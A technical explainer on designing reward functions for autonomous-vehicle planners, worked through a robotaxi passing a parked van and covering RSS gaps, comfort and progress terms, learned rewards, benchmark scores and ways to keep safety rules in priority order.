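### The RSS distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a framework for calculating how much room a car needs to avoid a crash under worst-case assumptions about how others drive. Unlike TTC, it detects tailgating. For one car following another, the minimum distance is

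$$d_{\min} = v_r t_r + \tfrac{1}{2} a t_r^2 + \frac{(v_r + a t_r)^2}{2 b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 b_{\max}}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $t_r$ is the reaction time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at $a$ throughout the reaction time and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$, while the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$ from the start.

Suppose, for illustration, that both cars travel at 14 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration of 2 m/s². During the reaction time the taxi covers 7.25 metres and reaches 15 m/s. On a dry road it then brakes at 4 m/s² and needs another 28.1 metres to stop. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 12.25 metres. The difference is 23.1 metres, so that is the gap the taxi must keep. The same calculation with lower braking limits gives the wet-road values:

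| Road (illustrative limits) | Taxi brakes at | Front car brakes at | Gap to a car at 14 m/s | Gap to the stopped van |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 23.1 m | 35.4 m |
| Wet | 3 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 28.4 m | 44.8 m |

An ODD condition such as a wet road can enter a reward term through the required gap, $d_{\min}$. A simple violation measure is the share of that gap that is missing, $\max(0,\, 1 - d/d_{\min})$, where $d$ is the actual gap. A taxi following at 25 metres has a violation of 0 on the dry road and 0.12 on the wet one. The designer doesn't need a separate reward for rain, but the state must include the road condition. Otherwise the planner receives different penalties for the same state and cannot learn when to leave a larger gap.

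The braking limits need to be set carefully because the required gap depends on the difference between the two cars' braking. The friction coefficients used earlier for the robotaxi's ODD, 0.7 and 0.4, limit any car to about 6.9 m/s² on the dry road and 3.9 m/s² on the wet one. If the front car is given these limits and the taxi's stay at 4 and 3 m/s², the required gap is 21.1 metres in the dry and 19.8 metres in the wet, which wrongly lets the taxi follow more closely in the rain. This happens because the taxi's guaranteed braking falls by a smaller proportion than the grip. If it falls in the same proportion, to about 2.3 m/s², the wet-road gap is 31.5 metres.

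For two cars approaching each other, Abouelazm and colleagues add both stopping distances. Under the dry-road limits, a taxi that has crossed the centre line at 14 m/s needs a gap of 71 metres to an oncoming car at the same speed. Both cars can stop within that gap, but the taxi cannot finish passing the van, because the oncoming car alone covers nearly 70 metres in the five seconds the pass takes.

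The formula covers only road users that the taxi has detected, so a pedestrian hidden behind the van does not affect it. It also says nothing about how bad a crash would be. (Engineers use RSS as a run-time check on planned actions too, which is a separate use.)

### A risk field built on RSS

A shortfall measure stops changing once the gap is long enough, and it treats the two directions separately. Abouelazm and colleagues combine them in a *risk field*, a penalty that is highest at the point of contact and fades in all directions:

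$$P = \frac{1}{\big(1 + (u_x/r_x)^{p_x} + (u_y/r_y)^{p_y}\big)^{4}}$$

Here $u_x$ and $u_y$ are the lengthwise and sideways gaps between the two vehicles. Each is the distance between the vehicles' centres minus half their combined length or width. The values $r_x$ and $r_y$ are the gaps the designer wants. The exponents $p_x$ and $p_y$ are 2 or 4, depending on whether the vehicles travel in the same direction, in opposite directions or across each other.

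The reward uses this formula twice and gives each result half the weight. The first version has fixed desired gaps of 2 metres lengthwise and 0.5 metres sideways. The second takes its desired gaps from RSS-style distances, which grow with speed. For crossing vehicles, the TTC penalty replaces the second version. If several road users are nearby, the reward counts only the riskiest one.

With the RSS gaps from the table, a taxi following 20 metres behind another car receives a penalty of 0.17 on the dry road and 0.42 on the wet one. At the desired gap the penalty is still 1/16, and it never reaches zero. The planner therefore has a slope to learn from at every gap, but the field is a poor violation measure for a rulebook, where a tiny difference in risk between two safe drives would override every lower-ranked rule.

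Implementations of the formula should also set negative gaps to zero. When the taxi is alongside the van, the two overlap lengthwise, so $u_x$ is negative, and an even exponent turns it into a large positive number. Without this correction, the formula would give almost no penalty for scraping past the van's side. With it, the penalty is 0.25 for a sideways gap of 0.4 metres and 0.06 for 0.5 metres. Half a metre may be acceptable beside a parked van, but it is far too little beside a cyclist, and the experiment included only vehicles and static obstacles.

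The team tested the reward in CARLA, at junctions without traffic lights. A policy received camera and lidar data and chose a target speed and a position in the lane, and a conventional planner turned these into a path. It trained at seven junctions and then drove at three new ones, with traffic at 50%, 75% and 100% of the maximum density. The comparison policies used the same reward with parts removed. The stronger of the two kept the terms for traffic rules, progress, driving style and comfort, and lacked only the risk term:

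| Traffic density | Collisions, without → with risk term | Leaving the road | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 64.0% → 73.1% |
| 75% | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 45.5% → 60.6% |
| 100% | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 48.4% |

The paper reports that collisions fell by 21% on average, but this figure matches the average difference in percentage points. The relative reduction is about two-fifths. The policy also drove off the road much more often, so part of the improvement came from replacing one kind of failure with another. The share of drives that reached the goal, which both kinds of failure reduce, rose by about 12 percentage points.

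The results are good evidence that a risk term helps a policy previously penalised only at impact. They don't show that the elaborate field works better than a simple TTC or headway penalty, since neither was among the baselines. The speeds were also low, with a maximum of 6 m/s in the reward and a desired speed of 4 m/s, less than a third of the robotaxi's speed. The policy also still crashes in a fifth to two-fifths of its drives, so it is far from ready for use on a road.

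### Comfort

Comfort terms usually penalise acceleration and jerk, which passengers feel as a jolt when the brakes engage or release. Little evidence from passengers supports the choice of limits. According to the 2024 review, the prevailing industry standard rates the vibration that reaches a passenger's spine, and the result depends on the length of the ride and the passenger's age and height. This makes the standard of little use for a taxi, which changes passengers often and sometimes drives empty. The review found no comfort standard suited to a driving reward, and describes passenger studies as too costly to repeat for every change.

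The 2025 reward sets its acceleration limit at 8 m/s², based on statistical limits from earlier work. This value scales the formula and is too high for passenger comfort. It exceeds the robotaxi's braking limit on a dry road. To find a limit that passengers accept, a designer still has to ask people who have ridden in the car.

With absolute values added (without them, braking would earn a bonus), the comfort term is

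$$-\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{|\text{acceleration}|}{a_{\max}} + \frac{|\text{steering rate}|}{v\,\kappa_{\max}} + \frac{|\text{jerk}|}{a_{\max}/\Delta t}\right)$$

where $\kappa_{\max}$ is the tightest curvature the car can drive and $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step.

A linear penalty on acceleration adds up to the same total for a gentle stop as for a hard one. Suppose the taxi stops from 14 m/s, either at 2 m/s² for 7 seconds or at 4 m/s² for 3.5 seconds. Acceleration multiplied by time is 14 in both cases, because it always equals the change in speed. Only the jerk term, which is small, penalises the hard stop more. At five steps a second, the two terms together (before the division by three) come to 9.25 for the gentle stop and 9.75 for the hard one. Squaring the acceleration solves this, because the hard stop's acceleration penalty is then twice as large.

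The alternative is to penalise only what exceeds a threshold. With an illustrative limit of 2 m/s², the gentle stop incurs no penalty and the hard stop is penalised only for the excess. This suits a rulebook, because ordinary driving has zero violation and the comparison can move on to the next rule. However, a simple pass-or-fail check at the threshold soon stops distinguishing between planners. NAVSIM checks comfort this way, and all 18 entries in a results table in *FlowR2A* score at least 99.8 out of 100 for comfort, while their progress scores range from 76 to 90.

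Comfort also conflicts with safety when the taxi has to brake hard. According to the review, two of the papers it examined penalise hard braking without an exception for emergencies. Xu and colleagues object to benchmark scores for the same reason, giving the example of a car that must swerve to avoid a falling scooter. A rulebook that ranks comfort last handles these cases correctly. In a weighted sum, the designer must ensure that the comfort penalty for the hardest possible stop is smaller than the safety penalty that the stop avoids.

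The boundaries between the four groups vary from paper to paper. Li and colleagues count lane keeping as comfort, the 2024 review lists it under traffic rules, and the 2025 reward puts it in a separate level for driving style. Headway appears under both safety and comfort, and a reward that includes it twice doubles its weight, perhaps by accident.

### Progress

The most direct way to reward progress is to reward the planner for reaching the destination. This reward is hard to exploit, but it gives the planner no guidance along the way. One paper in the review adds rewards at 40% and 60% of the route. Most designs instead reward progress at every step, and the details of that reward determine what the planner learns.

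The better version measures distance along the planned route. If $p_t$ is the taxi's position on the route at step $t$, the reward is $p_{t+1} - p_t$. Over a whole drive, these rewards add up to the distance covered along the route, regardless of speed, and reversing subtracts the reward for the distance lost. Speed matters only through the discount, a time limit or a separate penalty for delay, which the designer can set deliberately.

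Rewarding speed is much easier to exploit than rewarding progress, because a taxi can earn the reward by circling the block without getting closer to its destination. The review describes a related fault, in which a car is rewarded for progress while driving away from its goal. Measuring the straight-line distance to the goal prevents this but penalises the taxi whenever the road bends away from the destination.

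A third option is to penalise deviation from a target speed. In most papers the target is fixed, often at the speed limit, which is wrong in dense traffic or rain. A fixed target also penalises waiting. Abouelazm and colleagues deliberately leave out any penalty for running out of time, so that the car can wait when it has to, but their target-speed term gives a penalty of 0.125 for every step at a standstill. The mildest possible collision gives a penalty of 25. Without a discount, 200 steps of waiting would be penalised as much as driving gently into the obstacle, which is the failure they set out to prevent. A discount or a short episode may hide the problem in training. For the robotaxi, a safer design would set the target speed to zero whenever the lane is blocked and the oncoming lane isn't clear.

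Some papers in the review also reward overtaking. The taxi doesn't need a separate bonus for this, because passing the van already counts as progress along the route. The bonus could also teach it to overtake cars queuing at a red light.

### Traffic rules

Reward functions cover little of traffic law. The review found terms for staying in the lane, keeping to the speed limit, leaving a minimum headway and, in a few scenarios, giving way. The 2025 reward subtracts 1 point per step for any violation, so driving 1 km/h too fast brings the same penalty as driving 30 km/h too fast, and breaking two rules at once brings the same penalty as breaking one. This reward does not cover yielding to pedestrians at crossings.

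*Temporal logic* gives a more precise way to write traffic rules. It is a formal language for statements about how things develop over time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Consider an illustrative rule for the van: whenever any part of the taxi is over the centre line, the nearest oncoming car must be at least 71 metres away. Let $s$ be the distance from the taxi's outline to the line, negative when the taxi is over it, and let $g$ be the gap to the oncoming car. The rule is then

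$$\text{always}\;(s \ge 0 \;\text{ or }\; g \ge 71)$$

*Signal temporal logic*, a version for measured quantities, also assigns each drive a *robustness value*, which measures how far the drive is from breaking the rule or, if it is negative, how badly it breaks it. The method replaces "or" with the larger of two margins and "always" with the smallest value over time:

$$\rho = \min_t\, \max\big(s_t,\; g_t - 71\big)$$

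Suppose the taxi is 0.9 metres over the line beside the van, with the oncoming car 95 metres away. The margins are −0.9 and 24. The larger is 24, so the taxi complies. A moment later the taxi is 0.3 metres over the line and the car is 65 metres away, so the margins are −0.3 and −6. The larger is −0.3, and if this is the worst moment of the drive, the drive's robustness $\rho$ is −0.3. The taxi would have complied if it had been 0.3 metres further towards its own lane. The violation measure is $\max(0, -\rho)$, here 0.3.

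The example also shows a weakness, because it compares a 0.3-metre sideways margin with a 6-metre gap as if a metre meant the same in both directions. The designer should divide each margin by a typical size before comparing them, and the choice of sizes affects the result just as weights would.

Another weakness is that only the worst moment counts. A taxi that is 0.3 metres over the line for one second gets the same value as one that stays there for a whole street. The earlier rulebook example avoided this by measuring the distance the taxi travelled while over the line. That measure ignores how deep over the line the taxi was, so a designer who cares about both needs the area, which is depth multiplied by distance.

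Rules that apply over time are hard to express in a reward that depends only on the current step, because the planner cannot act on the worst margin so far unless the state includes it. The usual solution is to add a running minimum of the margin to the state and reward its change at each step. If the return is undiscounted, these changes add up to the final robustness value, apart from a fixed starting amount.

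### Learning what people value from how they drive

No commonly used formula measures courtesy. The taxi can follow every rule above and still annoy people, for instance by creeping forward while an oncoming driver is trying to get past.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward function under which recorded human driving would be the best choice. But Koev (2026) points out in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis from Delft, that infinitely many reward functions fit the same behaviour. One of them gives zero for everything, which makes every way of driving equally good. If drivers in the recordings wait behind the van, the recordings alone cannot show whether they are courteous, afraid of the oncoming traffic or unwilling to cross a solid line.

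The standard remedy is the *maximum-entropy* method, which assumes that drivers choose better drives more often, but not always. The probability of choosing a drive is proportional to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is its return. If 80% of drivers cross the line and 20% wait, the return of crossing must be higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.4$. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (Zhu and Zhao, 2021) identified the amount of computation as the main obstacle, because many methods had to solve a full reinforcement-learning problem for every candidate reward. Newer methods such as IQ-Learn, which Koev builds on, avoid this by learning the value of each action directly and deriving the reward from it.

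Mixed driving styles remain a problem. If half the drivers always cross and half always wait, the formula gives a difference of zero. The recovered reward describes a driver who is indifferent between crossing and waiting, although no such driver exists in the data.

Koev lets the designer choose the driving style the reward favours. A hand-written social term gives the car points for slowing down near a junction, in proportion to the number of vehicles nearby, and deducts points when another vehicle has to slow by more than 1 m/s. An angle sets the balance between this term and the car's own progress, from 0° (purely selfish) to 90° (purely altruistic). Training fits the recovered reward to the recorded driving while pulling it towards the chosen balance.

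Koev tested this in a junction simulator, on equal parts of selfish, cooperative and altruistic driving:

| Setting | Collisions | Arrivals | Time-outs | Time spent stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No social target | 18% | 24% | 58% | 52% |
| Selfish (0°) | 29% | 55% | 16% | 21% |
| Cooperative (45°) | 23% | 46% | 32% | 33% |
| Altruistic (90°) | 11% | 1% | 88% | 71% |

The angle setting clearly changes how the car drives, which is useful because a regulator could inspect the angle and compare it with the behaviour. But the altruistic car rarely reaches its destination. The social term rewards slowing down, so the car that stops in front of the junction and stays there gets the most reward. Courtesy means letting others go and then going oneself, so a measure of it would also have to check that the car eventually goes. The "drivers" were also policies trained for the purpose, and even the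 cooperative car crashed in nearly a quarter of its drives.

### Learning from comparisons and ratings

Recordings contain only what drivers did. People can also judge drives that nobody made, and *preference learning* fits a reward to such judgements. In the usual model, the probability that a person prefers drive A to drive B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

If three-quarters of people prefer crossing the line to squeezing past the van, the model must give crossing a reward about 1.1 higher. This requires data like the answers Helou's group collected for *The Reasonable Crowd*. The model assumes a common scale for everyone, so firmly opposed preferences from a passenger and a cyclist again average out to no strong preference.

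Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset uses ratings instead of comparisons. It contains 4,021 driving segments of 20 seconds each, which Waymo selected from its logs for situations such as construction zones, debris and overtaking on narrow roads. For each rated scene, trained raters identify the moment when the car must make a decision. A model generates up to 64 trajectories, software reduces them to about a dozen, and the raters choose three, at least one of which must be good.

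Each trajectory starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or poor efficiency. They may deduct more when several problems occur together. These deductions are weights rather than a priority order. In the van example, the standard deductions alone would give waiting a score of 9 (inefficient), crossing the line 8 (illegal) and squeezing past 8 (unsafe). A taxi that learned from these scores would wait indefinitely, because a five-second trajectory cannot show that the van will still be there in an hour.

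To score a new plan, Xu and colleagues compare it with the three rated trajectories and call the result the *rater feedback score*. Around each trajectory they draw a box at 3 seconds and another at 5 seconds. At speeds of 11 m/s or more, the box extends 1 metre to each side and 4 metres forwards and backwards at 3 seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. At low speeds it shrinks to half that size. A plan inside the box gets the trajectory's full rating $s$. Outside, the score falls quickly:

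$$s \times 0.1^{\,\max(q-1,\;0)}$$

Here $q$ is the plan's distance from the trajectory divided by the size of the box, in whichever direction gives the larger value. The method takes the best result over the three trajectories, averages the scores at the two times, and raises any final score below 4 to 4. A plan that is 1.5 metres to the side of a 10-point trajectory at 3 seconds ($q = 1.5$) scores 3.2 at that time. If it is inside the box at 5 seconds, it scores 10 at that time and 6.6 overall.

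The boxes are wide compared with the clearances that matter in a city. If the rated trajectory passes the van with 1.2 metres to spare, a plan that leaves only 0.3 metres can still fall inside the box and receive the full rating. Because the minimum score is 4, a plan that hits a pedestrian can also score the same as a safe plan that the raters never considered.

To validate the score, the Waymo team showed that it rises from 7.14 to 7.39 as a model gets relevant training data, more cameras and several attempts per scene. A sensible score should rise with these changes, but this doesn't test whether raters would agree with it on new plans. The score has nonetheless become a standard measure. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) averages it over eleven scenario categories, giving each equal weight regardless of how many scenes it contains.

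Several teams now train on the score as a reward, which makes its gaps more serious. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) identify two loopholes in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. The score checks only the positions at 3 and 5 seconds, so a plan can deviate between those times without penalty. It also takes the best result over the three trajectories, so a model can learn to match whichever highly rated trajectory is easiest to reproduce in the training scenes, instead of learning what made it good.

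They changed the reward for training and kept the original score for evaluation. The new reward checks the position at every second from 1 to 5. It also replaces the maximum with a weighted sum over all three trajectories, in which the weights depend only on the ratings:

$$\tilde{R} = \sum_p w_p\, y_p\, d_p, \qquad w_p = \frac{e^{\tau y_p}}{\sum_q e^{\tau y_q}}$$

In this formula, $y_p$ is the rating of trajectory $p$, $d_p$ is the factor between 0 and 1 for how closely the plan follows that trajectory, and $\tau$ controls how strongly high ratings dominate. Suppose the ratings are 10, 6 and 4, and $\tau$ is 0.3, the value used in the paper. A plan that follows only the best trajectory scores 6.8, and one that follows only the worst scores 0.5. The original score would give 10 and 4, so the new reward separates good plans from bad ones much more sharply. However, two equally good alternatives,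 such as waiting and crossing, have to share the weight, and a plan that falls inside both boxes scores higher than a plan that commits to one.

The team trained on 338 scenes and tested on 100 others, where the starting model scored about 7.7. Training with the original score as the reward raised this to 7.99, and the full set of changes raised it to 8.21. The weighted sum seems to account for the gain over the original reward. On its own (with $\tau$ at 1.0) it reached 8.15, whereas the extra checks alone reached 7.97, slightly below the original reward's 7.99. The team also used the 100 test scenes to choose when to stop training, so all these figures are probably a little too high, and differences of a few hundredths are not meaningful.

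The evaluation still used the original score, which ignores the positions at 1, 2 and 4 seconds. Any improvement at those times would not have changed the score, so the poor result is not evidence against the extra checks. Testing whether the checks stopped the wandering would require a separate measure of the path between 3 and 5 seconds, or new ratings from people who see the whole trajectory.

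## Combining requirements into one reward

Training maximises a single number, so the robotaxi's priority order has to be turned into a formula. The suggested order puts collisions first, then clearance, being blocked, crossing the solid line and, last, lost time. When the oncoming lane is clear, this order ranks crossing the line above waiting, and waiting above squeezing past the van. A formula that encodes the order correctly must give the same ranking.

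The measures first need a common scale. This example divides missing clearance by 1 metre, distance over the line by 40 metres and lost time by 60 seconds (all illustrative values). The table omits the collision rule because none of the options involves a collision.

| Option | Clearance | Blocked | Line | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Squeeze past | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |

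### Weighted sums

The usual method is to multiply each violation by a weight and add up the results. According to Abouelazm and colleagues (2025), most designers choose the weights using expert knowledge and have to adjust them by hand for different scenarios.

With every weight set to 1, the penalty is 2.00 for waiting, 0.58 for crossing and 0.73 for squeezing past. Crossing correctly ranks first, but squeezing past wrongly ranks above waiting. Raising the clearance weight to 4 corrects this by increasing the penalty for squeezing past to 2.53. But if the taxi is 40 centimetres short of the required clearance instead of 60, that penalty falls to 1.73 and squeezing past again ranks above waiting. A weight determines how much the planner will violate one requirement to better satisfy another, and with any finite weight it will accept a small enough violation of the more important one.

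Combining penalties for waiting and collisions into one reward can make a crash preferable to waiting. Suppose a van is blocking the lane, and the reward function deducts 0.1 points for each second of waiting and 5 points for a collision, which also ends the episode. A planner that expects the van to stay for more than 50 seconds gets a higher return by driving into it at once.

A larger penalty only postpones the problem. At 100 points the break-even wait is 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, and an abandoned van can stay longer than that. The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues makes a related point: a collision penalty is hard to interpret by itself because its effect depends on the size of the other terms. (Designers can calibrate the penalty against an acceptable crash risk before training.)

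Discounting can hide this fault. With the earlier example's discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty for waiting stays below 2 points, so waiting always scores better than the 5-point crash. At 0.999 the limit is 20 points, and crashing scores better if the wait would exceed about 58 seconds. An engineer who raises the discount factor to give later rewards more weight could make the taxi ram a van instead of waiting, without changing the reward function.

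The risk terms in Abouelazm and colleagues' 2025 reward function increase the penalty for the crash by a finite amount, while the penalty for waiting still grows without limit. Replacing the time penalty with a reward for progress is more reliable. A waiting taxi then receives no reward or penalty, so a crash can't improve its total reward unless it somehow opens the way.

### Weights that shrink by level

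Instead of choosing each weight separately, a designer can give the top level a weight of 1 and multiply by a fixed ratio $\beta$ at each level below it. The weights are then $1, \beta, \beta^2$ and so on. If each rule is either met or broken, the order holds when breaking one rule costs more than breaking all the rules below it:

$$\beta + \beta^2 + \dots + \beta^n < 1$$

This is true for any number of levels if $\beta$ is one half or less. With $\beta = 0.8$ it already fails at three levels, because $0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44$. Breaking the top rule then incurs a smaller penalty than breaking both rules below it.

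The van example shows the same fault. In the yes/no version below, the taxi breaks the time rule if it loses more than 30 seconds, an illustrative threshold. Lower costs are better.

| Terms and ratio | Wait | Cross | Squeeze past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, 0.8 | 1.312 | 0.640 | 1.000 |
| Yes/no, 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| Graded, 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.135 | 0.617 |
| Graded, 0.25 | 0.266 | 0.033 | 0.602 |

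With a ratio of 0.8, waiting gets a larger penalty than squeezing past because it breaks two lower-priority rules. A ratio of 0.5 restores the intended order, but only if the terms are yes/no. With graded terms, squeezing past gets a slightly smaller penalty than waiting, because a clearance violation of 0.6 no longer receives the full weight of its level. A ratio of 0.25 corrects this case but would fail if the taxi were only 20 centimetres short of the required clearance.

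In their 2025 reward, Abouelazm and colleagues give progress and risk a weight of 1, driving style 0.25 and comfort about 0.06, so each level has a quarter of the weight of the one above. Traffic rules sit above these levels, with a fixed penalty of 1 per step. The paper takes its hierarchy from rulebooks but ranks progress much higher than a rulebook usually does, because a planner with too little reward for progress may learn to stay parked. A weight in a summed reward both expresses a priority and gives the planner an incentive to act, and these purposes can call for different values.

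Rewards also accumulate over time. Suppose three yes/no rules have weights of 9, 3 and 1. At any single step, the weights preserve the priority order, because 9 is more than 3 + 1. But breaking the least important rule for ten steps adds up to a penalty of 10, while breaking the most important rule for one step gives a penalty of 9. At five steps a second, a planner maximising total reward over a drive would therefore break the most important rule for one step to avoid breaking the least important one for two seconds.

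The 2025 reward has this problem too. Before discounting, and not counting the progress lost in a crash, its total penalty for 25 steps slightly above the speed limit equals its penalty for the gentlest possible collision.

Larger gaps between the weights can fix this in principle. For one step at any level to outweigh a minute of violations at all the levels below, each weight has to be 301 times the one below it, since a minute has 300 steps. With five levels, the top weight is then about 8.2 billion times the bottom one. The 32-bit numbers common in neural networks carry about seven significant digits, so the lowest level would be lost to rounding. A one-in-a-billion chance of a collision would also outweigh eight steps of delay, and a taxi moving through traffic can hardly get its risk that low.

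It is usually better to score each rule once per drive, for example by its worst moment or by its total capped at 1. The number of steps then no longer matters, but the planner gets less guidance during the drive.

### A reward that preserves the ranking

Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, give a formula of this type with a proof. They arrange $N$ rules in a single line from most to least important and rank each trajectory by the rules it satisfies. With three rules, a trajectory that satisfies only the first has rank 4, ahead of one that satisfies the second and third, which has rank 5. The general formula is

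$$r(\rho) = 2^N - \sum_{i=1}^{N} 2^{N-i}\,\text{step}(\rho_i)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the robustness value of rule $i$, which is negative if the trajectory breaks the rule. The step function is 1 if $\rho_i$ is zero or more and 0 otherwise. Rank 1 is the best. The reward is

$$R(\rho) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a^{N-i+1}\,\text{step}(\rho_i) + \frac{\rho_i}{N}\right)$$

By the theorem, a trajectory with a better rank always gets a strictly higher reward if $a > 2$ and every $\rho_i$ lies between $-a/2$ and $a/2$.

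To see why, let rule $k$ be the most important rule on which two trajectories differ. The better trajectory earns $a^{N-k+1}$ for satisfying it, while the other can earn at most $a + a^2 + \dots + a^{N-k}$ from lower-priority rules. If there are any such rules, this sum is smaller than $a^{N-k+1}$ by more than $a$. The second part of the formula, the average robustness, can differ by at most $a$ between the two trajectories, so it cannot close the gap. If $k$ is the lowest rule, the better trajectory leads by $a$, and the averages differ by less than $a$. The condition $a > 2$ applies the rule of one half again, with a small margin for the average.

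For the van, let $a = 2.01$, the value that Veer and colleagues use, and apply the taxi's order with the 30-second limit on lost time. Leaving out the average, which shifts each score by about 1 at most, the formula gives:

| Option | Rules satisfied | Rank | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | Collision, clearance, blocked, time | 3 | 59.3 |
| Wait | Collision, clearance, line | 6 | 53.2 |
| Squeeze past | Collision, blocked, line, time | 9 | 47.0 |

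The order is right whether the taxi is short of clearance by 60 centimetres or by one. However, the rank does not depend on the size of a violation, so a crash at 2 m/s has the same rank as one at 14 m/s if the other rules come out the same. Only the average robustness distinguishes them, and the average gives every rule equal weight. Between two drives of equal rank, a little more punctuality can therefore make up for a harder impact. A planner using Censi's rulebooks, which grade violations by size, would always choose the softer impact if harm ranks first.

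The planner that Veer and colleagues run on the car improves a trajectory by following the slope of the reward. The step function in the theorem has no useful slope, so they replace it with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. As a result, the theorem's guarantee no longer holds near the boundary between meeting and missing a rule. For example, with two rules, $a = 2.01$ and a sigmoid of sharpness 30 (the value in their illustration), a trajectory that meets the first rule by 0.01 and misses the second by 0.5 gets a reward of about 2.1. A trajectory that misses the first by 0.01 and meets the second by 0.5 ranks lower but gets about 4.0.

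Reinforcement learning does not need this approximation. It estimates the effect of an action from sampled returns, so the reward can have jumps. A designer could use the exact formula, provided that the planner receives the reward once for the whole drive. If the planner received it at every step, many small gains could again outweigh one serious violation. However, a single reward at the end gives the planner little guidance.

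The paper's experiments did not involve reinforcement learning. The planner compared 7,776 rough trajectories, picked the one with the highest reward and refined it in ten steps, all in about a tenth of a second. In the road scenarios, the controlled car approached a stationary car and changed lanes, swerved onto the shoulder or stopped, depending on its speed and the traffic beside it. It passed a double-parked car without leaving its lane. All six scenarios used the same settings, which is an advantage over weights that need tuning for each case. But six simulations in which the planner knew the other cars' future movements are weak evidence of how well the method works on a street.

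The formula reproduces whatever order the designer supplies. With their rule list, a robotaxi that could stop in time would also stay stopped behind the van, because the list ranks not crossing the solid line above keeping a minimum speed of 2 m/s and has no rule about being blocked.

### The limit for continuous measures

The theorem works because each rule is either met or broken, which leaves only $2^N$ ranks. No formula can combine two or more continuous measures into a single reward that preserves their lexicographic order and respects the exact size of every violation. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) cites this result from the economist Gérard Debreu's 1954 work.

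A standard argument shows that no function $f$ can score every combination of missing clearance $c$ and lost time $t$ while always ranking clearance first. Suppose such a function existed, with lower scores for better drives. For each value of $c$, a drive that loses one minute must score higher than a drive that loses none, so there is an interval between $f(c,0)$ and $f(c,1)$. The intervals for different values of $c$ can't overlap, because any drive with less missing clearance must score below any drive with more. Each interval contains at least one fraction, so every real number $c$ would have a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions. The argument applies to every formula, including one computed by a neural network.

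Computers store rounded numbers, and for those an exact formula does exist. If the designer measures missing clearance in whole centimetres and lost time in whole seconds up to ten minutes, the cost

$$601\,c + t$$

reproduces the order exactly, since one centimetre always outweighs the maximum of 600 seconds. Each further measure multiplies the weights again, so fine rounding leads back to weights in the billions.

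Coarser rounding keeps the weights manageable but discards information. With a single threshold at 1 metre of clearance, 1.2 metres scores the same as 1.0, and a shortfall of 5 centimetres scores the same as one of 60. The planner again has an incentive to drive right at the threshold, where a small perception error can put the taxi below it. Using several thresholds reduces these effects but requires more levels.

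Treating small differences as ties can make preferences circular. Suppose clearance takes priority over time, but clearance differences of less than 1 centimetre count as ties. Drives A, B and C fall short of the required clearance by 0, 0.8 and 1.6 centimetres and lose 20, 10 and 0 seconds. B beats A on time, C beats B on time, and A beats C on clearance. No reward function can represent this, because it would have to score B above A, C above B, and A above C. Rounding clearance to fixed steps avoids the circle, but two nearly identical drives may then round to different steps.

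Penlington and colleagues gradually approach the priority order with a weighted sum in which each weight shrinks relative to the one above it as the optimisation proceeds. The sum ranks any two decisions correctly from some point on, but that point depends on the pair, and in general no finite setting of the weights ranks every pair correctly.

In a two-dimensional test problem with 10,000 random starting points, the search reached the lexicographic optimum from only 2.5% of them when the weights separated quickly, but from all of them when the weights separated very slowly. When the top rule dominates too early, the search settles wherever that rule is locally satisfied, and the lower rules can no longer move it to a better solution. This is evidence against starting any search, including a training run, with very large weights, although the method optimises single plans and does not train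 a policy.

In the driving experiment, the weights separated so slowly that after the 480 steps allowed for each plan, each was only about 2.2 times the next. Because violations are graded, this ratio still allows many trade-offs between rules. In a scenario where another vehicle cuts in, the method produced a lexicographically better drive than optimising the rules one after another in 13 of 15 variants. However, it did not reliably protect the top rule, which covers collisions and clearance. Its average violation of that rule was 0.0038, compared with 0.00006 for the other approach.

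### Gates and the PDM score

Multiplication is another way to give safety priority. A gate is a factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies the rest of the reward. If a collision sets its gate to 0, no amount of progress or comfort can make up for the collision.

The best-known example is the PDM score, with which the NAVSIM benchmark rates a planned trajectory of four seconds:

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

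$NC$ is the gate for collisions that are the car's fault, and $DAC$ is the gate for staying on the drivable area. Inside the average, $EP$ measures progress, $TTC$ measures time to collision, and $C$ measures comfort. All five range from 0 to 1, and the result is usually multiplied by 100 for reporting.

If each van option gets full marks except where its description rules them out, waiting scores 7/12, or 0.58, because it makes no progress. Crossing the solid line and squeezing past the van both score 1, because the formula has no term for the line or for sideways clearance. The gates handle collisions, but the score doesn't capture the taxi's conflict between making progress, obeying the solid line and keeping enough clearance.

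The nuPlan benchmark uses the same structure with more terms, as *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes. It adds gates for driving in the right direction and for not getting stuck, and its average weights time to collision, progress, speed limits and comfort in the ratio 5:5:4:2. If crossing counted as driving against the traffic and waiting counted as being stuck, both would score 0, and only squeezing past, the worst option in the taxi's order, would have a positive score.

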